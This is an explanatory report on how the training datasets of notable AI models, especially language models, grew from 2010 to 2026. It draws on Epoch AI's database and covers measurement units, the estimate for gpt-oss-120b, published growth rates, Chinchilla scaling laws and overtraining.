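# Training dataset sizes of notable AI models, 2010 to 2025

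## How is the size of a training dataset measured?

A training dataset is the set of examples a machine learning model learns from, such as photographs for a model that recognises objects or text for a language model that predicts the next word. Language models' datasets have grown enormously since 2010. In September 2010, researchers at Johns Hopkins University described a language model that had learned from about 6.4 million words. In April 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B, for which the count was 36 trillion. Both figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose database is often cited for how much data AI models use. The growth matters partly because larger datasets have helped to make models better and partly because the supply of human-written text is limited.

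Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). An epoch is one full pass through the training data. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth from a thousand to a million is three orders of magnitude.

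### What Epoch AI counts

According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database began with *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 study of computing power by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. The first collection of dataset sizes, *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes*, covered just over 200 models. By November 2026, the database held 3,731 models, 1,128 of them labeled "notable", according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

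Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria: over 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, if that is more), over a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or historical significance. Staff can also add a model at their discretion. Epoch AI's older manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, sets a lower citation threshold of 1,000, and the public introduction to the data still gives that figure.

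The list is a hand-picked set of prominent models, and it covers some years much more thoroughly than others. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards in the full database but only 131 from 2010 to 2018, so the early part of any trend line is based on few models.

For each model, the database records the number of distinct datapoints, without multiplying by the number of epochs. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes the figures, gives the example of a learner who studies the same 100 bird photographs several times and still has a training set of 100.

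What counts as a datapoint depends on the task. It is an image for image classification, a caption for image captioning, a word for a language model, and a timestep for a game-playing system. Epoch AI's instructions for filling in the database, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, give 1.28 million images for a well-known 2015 image classifier and 10 million timesteps for a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. Sizes can be meaningfully compared only within a domain, so these figures do not show that the Atari system had eight times as much data.

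The unit also varies within language. A text classifier's datapoint is a whole training example, which may be a sentence or a document. For translation, the same instructions give two units, words in the input language in the summary table and sentence pairs in the worked examples. The choice of unit can change the figure about tenfold. One standard English–French collection contains 36 million sentence pairs, but Epoch AI lists RNNsearch-50, a 2014 translation model trained on that collection, at 350 million, which matches the 348 million words that its developers reported.

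### Words and tokens

The official unit for models that predict the next word is the word. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* argues for words because a token count depends on which program split the text into tokens, and developers do not always name it. Token counts are also confusing because some older research treated each run of several consecutive words as a single token.

Developers now mostly report dataset sizes in tokens, which have to be converted to words. GPT-3 is the standard worked example. OpenAI listed five sources of text, with 410, 19, 12, 55 and 3 billion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, the total of 499 billion tokens converts to 374 billion words, the figure in the published table. The factor is also 0.75 for German and Spanish, but 1 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The instructions describe these factors as "mainly guesstimates", intended only to give the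 right order of magnitude.

Sometimes a file size is the only information available. OpenAI reported 40 gigabytes of text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, which is 8 billion words at 200 million English words per gigabyte. The published table lists 11 billion for GPT-2, which is the equivalent of 8 billion words in tokens. This is one sign that the people filling in the table have not always recorded sizes in words.

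Comparing Epoch AI's main table with its second table shows the mixture. The second table compares each dataset's size, mostly in tokens, with the model's size.

| Model | Developer | Main table (trillions) | Second table (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Meta | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| DBRX | Databricks | 9.0 | 12 |
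| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | 15 | 15 |

The tables give some dataset sizes in words and others in tokens. Falcon-180B's developers reported 3.5 trillion tokens, which a note in the second table converts to 2.625 trillion words, but both tables list Llama 3 in tokens. Meta trained both Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, yet the main table lists one in words and the other in tokens. The mixed units also make DBRX's dataset look 60% as large as Llama 3-70B's in the main table, although it was 80% as large when both are measured in tokens.

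Confusing tokens with words can mislead a reader who is comparing two particular models, but it hardly affects the long-term trend. Mistaking tokens for words inflates a figure by a third, or 0.12 orders of magnitude, while the growth from 6.4 million to 36 trillion is nearly seven orders of magnitude. Even in the worst case, with every early entry in words and every late one in tokens, the mixture would account for less than 2% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

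### How certain an entry is

Other errors are much larger. Each record has one of three confidence grades, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines as 90% confidence intervals. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31, in either direction. The top of a Speculative interval is therefore almost 1,000 times the bottom. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates these numerical definitions to June 2024; before that, the grades described in words how many assumptions an estimate needed.

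Each record has a single grade for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the grade reflects whichever of the three is most uncertain, usually compute. A reliable dataset size, such as one copied directly from the developer's own paper, can therefore have a poor grade.

When a developer doesn't report a dataset's size, Epoch AI either leaves the field empty or estimates it from limited evidence. The best-known estimate is for GPT-4, whose dataset size OpenAI never published. The notes in *Compute-intensive models*, a public view of part of the database from early 2025, start from second-hand reports that the model processed 13 trillion tokens over two epochs. Halving that for a single epoch and multiplying by 0.75 words per token gives 4.9 trillion words, an estimate graded Speculative. If the model had trained for one epoch instead of two, the estimate would double.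 For Doubao-pro, a 2024 model from ByteDance, the estimate starts from a report of 500 terabytes of data, of which the company used about a tenth. At 167 million tokens per gigabyte, 50 terabytes works out to 8.35 trillion tokens.

### The case of gpt-oss-120b

The largest dataset in the main table belongs to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. The entry is 150 trillion, four times the next largest. OpenAI did not report this number, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the dataset only as text with "trillions of tokens".

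The 150 trillion almost certainly comes from working backwards from compute. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six. Hence the rule of thumb that Epoch AI uses for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × datapoints × epochs

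The rule works well when all the inputs are public. For Llama 2-70B, it gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A separate calculation in Epoch AI's documentation, based on the hours that Meta's chips ran, gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

For gpt-oss-120b, the calculation must count only active parameters, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 128 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only four of them for any given token. As a result, only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters are used in the computation for each token. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 5.1 billion gives about 160 trillion tokens. Rounding or a slightly different compute figure would explain the small gap between this result and the entry.

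Epoch AI's compute estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is reasonable, but it could easily be off by a factor of two. It has to be derived from the one hard number that OpenAI disclosed, 2.1 million hours of training on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit ones. Training runs typically reach 30–50% of the maximum. If OpenAI trained the model in 16-bit, those hours would provide between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for roughly 75 to 120 trillion tokens. In 8-bit, they would provide enough for about 145 to 245 trillion tokens. OpenAI did not state which precision it used in the main phase of training. Epoch AI's estimate would require about a third of the maximum speed in 8-bit, which is within the typical range, but an implausible two thirds in 16-bit.

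A bigger difficulty is that dividing compute by parameters gives the number of datapoints multiplied by the number of epochs, because training uses compute on every token processed, including repeats. OpenAI did not report the number of epochs, so the 150 trillion could be 150 trillion different tokens or 30 trillion read five times. Under the database's own rule, only distinct tokens count.

The entry for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the same release, makes repetition look likely. Epoch AI lists 23 trillion tokens for it, again roughly what the division gives, but OpenAI describes a single dataset for both models. Since one dataset cannot contain both 23 trillion and 150 trillion distinct tokens, either the larger model was trained on the text several times or the smaller one was trained on only part of it. In both cases, the two entries measure the lengths of the training runs.

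The same division produces the opposite error for GPT-3, an underestimate of the dataset's size. Its 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and 175 billion parameters imply about 300 billion tokens processed, but OpenAI had collected 499 billion. Epoch AI's second table is clearer because it has separate columns for distinct and processed tokens. For Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024 with no disclosed dataset, the table lists 29 trillion processed tokens and leaves the distinct column blank. The 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b likewise belongs in the processed column, and it is a poor guide to how much text OpenAI gathered.

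### The models with no figure at all

OpenAI disclosed chip-hours and a parameter count for gpt-oss-120b, but developers have disclosed neither for most of the leading closed models, whose weights are not released. *Compute-intensive models* gives no dataset size for xAI's Grok-3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from February 2025, or for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Epoch AI's main table, which runs to August 2025, has no dataset size for GPT-5 or any Claude or Gemini model.

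Disclosure has since worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The evidence for 2026 is more indirect. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor citing Stanford University's AI Index, lists dataset size among the details missing for recent OpenAI and Anthropic releases.

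Some Chinese developers still publish the size of their training datasets. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), a log of changes to its copy of the database, lists 35 trillion for LongCat-2.0, from June 2026. The same update leaves the size blank for MiniMax-M3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, but both entries were new in August and Epoch AI may fill them in later.

Since about 2024, most models with recorded dataset sizes have been open-weight, many of them from Meta and Chinese laboratories. Models without recorded sizes have used more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which has no recorded dataset size, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about nine times the highest figure for any model in the main table with a known dataset size (a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 30 trillion tokens). xAI may have used that compute for more text, a larger model or repeated passes over the same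 text. Some unrecorded datasets could be well above the recorded maximum, and a trend line fitted to the known sizes cannot correct for their absence.

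## How fast did training datasets grow?

Among notable language models with a known dataset size, the largest datasets grew about 70-fold between 2020 and 2025, after several years of little growth. The table lists six well-known models from Epoch AI's data, with sizes given in words converted to tokens at three quarters of a word per token.

| Model | Date | Size as listed | Unit of listed size | Size in tokens |
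|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM (Johns Hopkins University) | September 2010 | 6.4 million | words | 8.5 million |
| GNMT (Google) | September 2016 | 390 billion | words | 520 billion |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 11 billion | tokens | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 374 billion | words | 499 billion |
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion | tokens | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | tokens | 36 trillion |

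Training datasets grew about 60,000-fold in the six years from RNN LM to GNMT, partly because the series starts with RNN LM, a small model even for its time. Fourteen months after RNN LM, researchers at NEC Laboratories and Princeton University published a model trained on 850 million words, 130 times as many as RNN LM.

By this count, the largest dataset then hardly grew for almost four years, and GPT-3's was slightly smaller than GNMT's. GNMT was a translation system trained on texts paired with their translations, and Google had far more of that material than most developers of general language models were using. GPT-2's dataset was about a fiftieth the size of GNMT's. If translation systems are left out, growth was smoother but still slow. The largest early dataset is then the 42 billion words used to train GloVe, a 2014 Stanford method for representing words as lists of numbers. More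 than six years later, GPT-3's dataset was nine times as large, which is growth of about 1.4 times a year.

Growth was much faster after GPT-3. From its 499 billion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion is a 72-fold increase in 4.9 years:

(36 trillion ÷ 499 billion)^(1/4.9) ≈ 2.4 times a year

A rate calculated from two models depends on which models are chosen, but this one is fairly stable. Mistakenly starting from GPT-3's word count would raise it only to 2.5, and ending with the doubtful figure of 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b would raise it to 3.0.

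Meta's Llama 4 models, released the same month as Qwen3, could also serve as the endpoint. Epoch AI lists all three at 30 trillion tokens. Meta's model card gives about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick, so Epoch's figure presumably describes the whole collection of data. If Scout's 40 trillion tokens were all distinct, its dataset would be larger than Qwen3's, and datasets would have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since GPT-3. But Scout's tokens include images as well as text, and some may be repeats.

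### Why published growth rates differ

Published estimates of how fast language training datasets grew range from 1.7 to 3.7 times a year. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply a dataset's size by 14 and the higher one by almost 700.

Researchers usually estimate the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's dataset size against its publication date and fitting a straight line. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. For example, a slope of 0.38 means that dataset sizes grow by a factor of 10^0.38, or about 2.4, each year.

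In Epoch AI's first collection of dataset sizes, from 2022, the training datasets of 79 language models going back to 1990 grew by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.28), or about 1.7 times a year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first estimated almost the same rate, a doubling every 15.8 months, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. In their 2024 revision, they kept only the roughly 80 large language models published between 2010 and 2024, and the estimate rose to 0.38. They calculated a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48, or between 1.9 and 3.0 times a year, by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and refitting the trend line each time.

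Epoch AI's current page gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year (0.57 orders of magnitude), well outside that interval. Chance variation within one sample is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The estimates cover different periods and kinds of model.

The choice of period explains much of the low 2022 figure. The figure averages the rapid growth of recent years with two decades in which researchers often used very small datasets, and the period ends before the jump from about one trillion tokens to tens of trillions. The 2022 collection showed signs of faster growth after 2014, but it contained too few models to establish this with confidence.

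The estimates of 2.4 and 3.7 both start in 2010 and differ mainly in which models they include. Epoch AI's current table covers every notable model that handles language, large or small. A straight line through all 199 of them has a slope of 0.56, or 3.7 times a year, which matches the published rate. Without the gpt-oss-120b outlier, the result is still 3.6.

### The effect of small benchmarks

Many of the small models in the table come from academic competitions. To compare designs fairly, researchers trained them on the same text and measured how well each predicted further text from the same source. Three especially popular collections were Penn Treebank, with about 1 million words, and WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, with about 2 million and 100 million words from Wikipedia. A model could become notable by setting a record on one of these benchmarks, even if it was trained on little text.

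Thirty-nine models in Epoch AI's table have dataset sizes that match these three collections. They make up almost half of the entries from March 2015 to the end of 2019, about a fifth of those from 2020 to June 2022, and none after that. Their absence from later entries raises the average size even if nobody builds a larger dataset.

The median dataset for notable language models grew about ten million-fold, from 2 million words in 2017 to about 20 trillion in 2025. The largest dataset had 130 billion words in 2017 and grew less than 300-fold over the same period, excluding gpt-oss-120b.

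Refitting the line without some of the small datasets shows how much they matter:

| Models included, 2010–2025 | Number of models | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in Epoch AI's table | 199 | 0.56 | 3.7 times |
| All except the 39 benchmark models | 160 | 0.50 | 3.2 times |
| Only datasets of at least 1 billion | 132 | 0.36 | 2.3 times |

The benchmark models account for part of the gap, but the rate is still 3.2 without them. The table also contains other small datasets, such as question-and-answer collections and film reviews, most of them from before 2018. Excluding everything below a billion lowers the rate to 2.3, close to the 2024 estimate for large language models. This last fit somewhat exaggerates the correction, because a fixed cutoff removes only low values, most of them early, and so flattens any rising trend.

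Since 2022, Epoch AI has evidently also added many models from 2017 onwards with small datasets, which lowers the middle of the trend and makes the later rise steeper. According to the 2022 collection, virtually all notable language models after 2016 were trained on more than 100 million words. The current table has 24 models from those years that were trained on fewer.

For most questions about how much text developers need, 2.4 times a year is the better figure, because it describes large models and agrees with the growth of the largest datasets since GPT-3. The rate of 3.7 times a year is correct for the average notable model, but projecting it forward would assume that the average dataset can keep catching up with the largest.

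### Vision

Image datasets grew more slowly. Across 55 vision models in the 2022 collection, dataset size grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, doubling roughly every three years. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used one of two standard datasets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) or ImageNet (about a million photographs). ImageNet was the largest in the collection during that period.

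From about 2016, a few developers used far larger vision datasets. The largest, Google's JFT-3B, had 3 billion images, about 3,000 times as many as ImageNet. A trend line through all the vision models barely shows this increase, because most researchers kept using the standard datasets. The average growth rate therefore understates how fast the largest vision datasets grew, though it overstates growth for the largest language datasets.

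### From late 2025 to 2026

The largest training dataset that any developer appears to have reported by the end of April 2026 had 48 trillion tokens, a third more than Qwen3's a year earlier. Xiaomi gives that count for MiMo-V2.5, an open-weight model that accepts text, images and audio, whose release ProPakistani (2026) covered in late April. If the largest dataset had kept growing 2.4 times a year after Qwen3, it would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by then.

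Inkling, which also accepts text, images and audio, has the next highest count, at 45 trillion training tokens according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives its release date as July 15, 2026.

Both counts include more than text, so they may not reflect any growth in text. If gpt-oss-120b is again left out, no other model known to have been trained mainly on text had yet matched Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion tokens for the smaller V4 model and 33 trillion for the larger. LongCat-2.0, the Chinese model from June 2026, was trained on 35 trillion.

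Developers that had been behind Alibaba kept adding data. DeepSeek's previous generation, V3, used 14.8 trillion tokens in December 2024, so the company more than doubled its total in about a year and a half. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, went from 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 in August 2025 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 in early 2026, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. DeepSeek's total grew about 1.7 times a year and Z.ai's about 1.5 times, both below the earlier rate of 2.4 times.

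*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens. It argues that a shortage of high-quality human text makes it essential to learn more from each token. Moonshot then trained the same model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The two stages total about 30 trillion tokens, although some of the text may appear in both.

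Other open-weight developers used much less:

- *Open-Source Speed Demon* gives 25 trillion tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, including machine-written text.
- The American company Arcee used 17 trillion for Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).
- *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a South Korean model.
- SK Telecom used about 8.2 trillion for A.X K2, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

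Larger models are no longer necessarily trained on more data. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro on only 27 trillion tokens, although the model has more than three times as many parameters as MiMo-V2.5.

The newest counts are also harder to compare. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, keep every token within a single word. Motif's allows a token to span several words, so the same text produces fewer tokens. *Motif 3* reports that the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tested. A 20% difference is small compared with 15 years of growth, but as large as the gap between the MiMo-V2.5 and Llama 4 Scout datasets.

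A growing share of the tokens is also synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote the text. Arcee's data included more than 8 trillion newly generated tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six fully open models from November, reports about 10 trillion. Total token counts can therefore rise while the amount of human-written text stays the same or falls.

Growth slowed after April 2025 but did not stop. The largest reported count grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year from GPT-3 to MiMo-V2.5, compared with 2.4 from GPT-3 to Qwen3. From Llama 3 in April 2024 to MiMo-V2.5, the factor was about 1.8 a year. Growth in text data may have slowed more than these figures show, because the latest records include images and audio.

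The slowdown may also be limited to developers that publish their numbers. The leading closed laboratories do not, and some open-weight developers have stopped. Moonshot gave exact counts for its earlier models, but NVIDIA lists the amount of text used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3 as "Undisclosed". *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K2, so the missing figure is one of the larger gaps in the 2026 record.

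## How did data grow relative to compute, and what did Chinchilla change?

Developers can use extra computing power to train a larger model or to train on more text. Until 2022 they mostly built larger models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then showed that the same compute would have produced better results with smaller models trained on far more text. Many developers have since used much more text than DeepMind recommended, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

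The trade-off follows from the rule of thumb for training compute. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens processed, including any repeats, the rule is:

C = 6ND

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling a model's size means halving its training text. This rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which left out some smaller computations that depend on how much text the model processes at once.

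### The 2020 advice

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many small models and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). They then worked out which model size gave the lowest loss for each compute budget:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Their exponents add up to 1 because N times D has to grow in proportion to C. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be 155 times larger and the text 6.5 times longer.

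"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its equations could not hold forever. If data grew as slowly as the paper recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The paper estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and the largest models of the next two years fell within that range.

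Those models followed the advice closely. GPT-3 processed only 1.7 tokens per parameter during training. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) had more parameters, 280 billion, but processed the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but processed only 270 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked the same question with larger experiments in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and data.

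| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted loss equation | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, for comparison | 0.73 | 0.27 |

For its training curves, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of each size for four lengths of time, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.

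The fixed-budget experiments covered nine amounts of compute, with models of many sizes trained at each. Within a budget, loss was higher both for models too small to make good use of the text and for models so large that the compute allowed training on too little of it. Plotted against model size, loss therefore formed a valley whose lowest point marked the best size for that budget.

The loss equation describes all the final results at once:

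L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. Minimising L while keeping 6ND equal to C gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% larger model and 1% more data would each reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow with the square root of compute, so with four times the compute, the optimal model is twice as large and trains on twice as much text.

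All three methods implied that Gopher was much too large for its compute budget. The best model for the same compute would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On a separate set of 62 varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

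The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla's developers also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, which improved results on its own, and the tokenizer and mix of text differed slightly. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from changes other than the balance between parameters and data. But Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their recommended model size against Kaplan and colleagues' at a smaller budget, 10²¹ FLOP, and theirs performed clearly better.

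The Chinchilla paper attributed the disagreement mainly to the training schedule. Training usually makes progressively smaller adjustments to a model's parameters, on a schedule set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and treated losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. Because the adjustments were still large at that point, short runs looked worse than they would have on their own schedules, which distorted the estimated trend. Kaplan and colleagues had also trained much smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work on another cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters. These turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model's parameters.

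### The 2024 replication

The loss equation contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the equation in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They excluded five outliers and refitted the equation to the other 240.

The published equation fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Its confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The interval for the parameter exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

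DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the fit was poor because their fitting program had stopped too early. It had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers triggered the early stop. Rounding the published values made the fit even worse.

The corrected equation has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which are almost equal, and gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. For Gopher's compute, the optimum is a model of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla's size and token count. The replication thus removed the one result that disagreed with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tested the original analysis under further changes and also found its guidance robust.

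### From compute to data

With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20. Putting that into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

D = √(20C/6)

This formula uses only a model's compute to estimate how much text it needs to be compute-optimal. The table compares those estimates with how much text developers used. The compute estimates come from Hoffmann and colleagues for Gopher and from Epoch AI for the other models.

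| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens by the formula (trillions) | Tokens used (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 | 15 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 15.6 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 | 14.8 | 400 |
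| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 | 36 | 1,640 |

Chinchilla matches the formula by construction, because the formula's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla. The earlier models used a third or less of the recommended amount of text, and the later ones used more than recommended, up to nine times as much for Qwen3.

Using more text than the formula gives isn't always overtraining, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data and the training method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments that Meta ran with compute budgets of up to 10²² FLOP. From these, Meta estimated that the best model for its largest training run would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. By that estimate, Llama 3.1-405B was almost exactly compute-optimal. Besiroglu and colleagues cite another study in which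 better data lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

### Why developers overtrain

Llama 3-70B is a clearer case of overtraining. Meta trained it on nearly as much text as the 405-billion-parameter model, so its training used far more compute than would be compute-optimal for a model of its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such overtraining as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to run.

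Chinchilla's rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and ignores what happens afterwards. Running a model costs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. If users put S tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total compute is:

6ND + 2NS

In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) use this sum as the budget when they look for the best model. Once S is three times D, running the model has used as much compute as training it. A smaller N reduces both terms, and a developer can recover some of the lost quality by increasing D.

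The corrected loss equation can be used to estimate how much more data a smaller model needs to match a larger one. A model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would reach the same loss after about 3.65 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Training it would take 30% more compute, but processing each token for users would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens for users, less than twice the number in Chinchilla's training. It would also fit on fewer chips.

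Training on more text can compensate for a smaller model only up to a point. The penalty for having too few parameters grows as the model shrinks, and below a certain size no amount of text can offset it.

Developers also tend to train a whole family of models on the same dataset, which raises the ratio of tokens to parameters for the small ones. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models shared one dataset, so the smaller has 286 tokens per parameter and the larger has 29. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models are now consistently smaller and more overtrained than Chinchilla's rule suggests.

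### How much of the rise comes from sparse models?

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI measured the number of tokens per active parameter in models with public weights. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they found that this number had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022 and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. That would be around 400 tokens per parameter.

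The ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on whether we count active or total parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, almost the same as Chinchilla. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 484 per active parameter and 15.5 per total parameter. When developers switch from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, to mixture-of-experts models, the active ratio jumps even if the total ratio stays the same.

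Dense models show that this isn't the whole explanation. The following figures from Epoch AI are for dense models of nearly equal size:

| Dense model | Released | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | February 2023 | 22 |
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 29 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 248 |

The ratio of tokens to parameters rose elevenfold in 19 months, faster than 3.1 times a year, without mixture-of-experts designs. Smaller dense models reached even higher ratios. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, has 438 tokens per parameter, more than DeepSeek-V3 has per active parameter. Overtraining was therefore widespread, though it is harder to judge for mixture-of-experts models because Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models.

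Studies of mixture-of-experts models agree that sparsity raises the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied sparsity, the share of a model's experts that stay inactive for each token. At a fixed compute budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Because compute per token depends on active parameters, these models could process more text with the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at all five budgets it examined. Some of DeepSeek-V3's high ratio is therefore expected of a compute-optimal sparse model.

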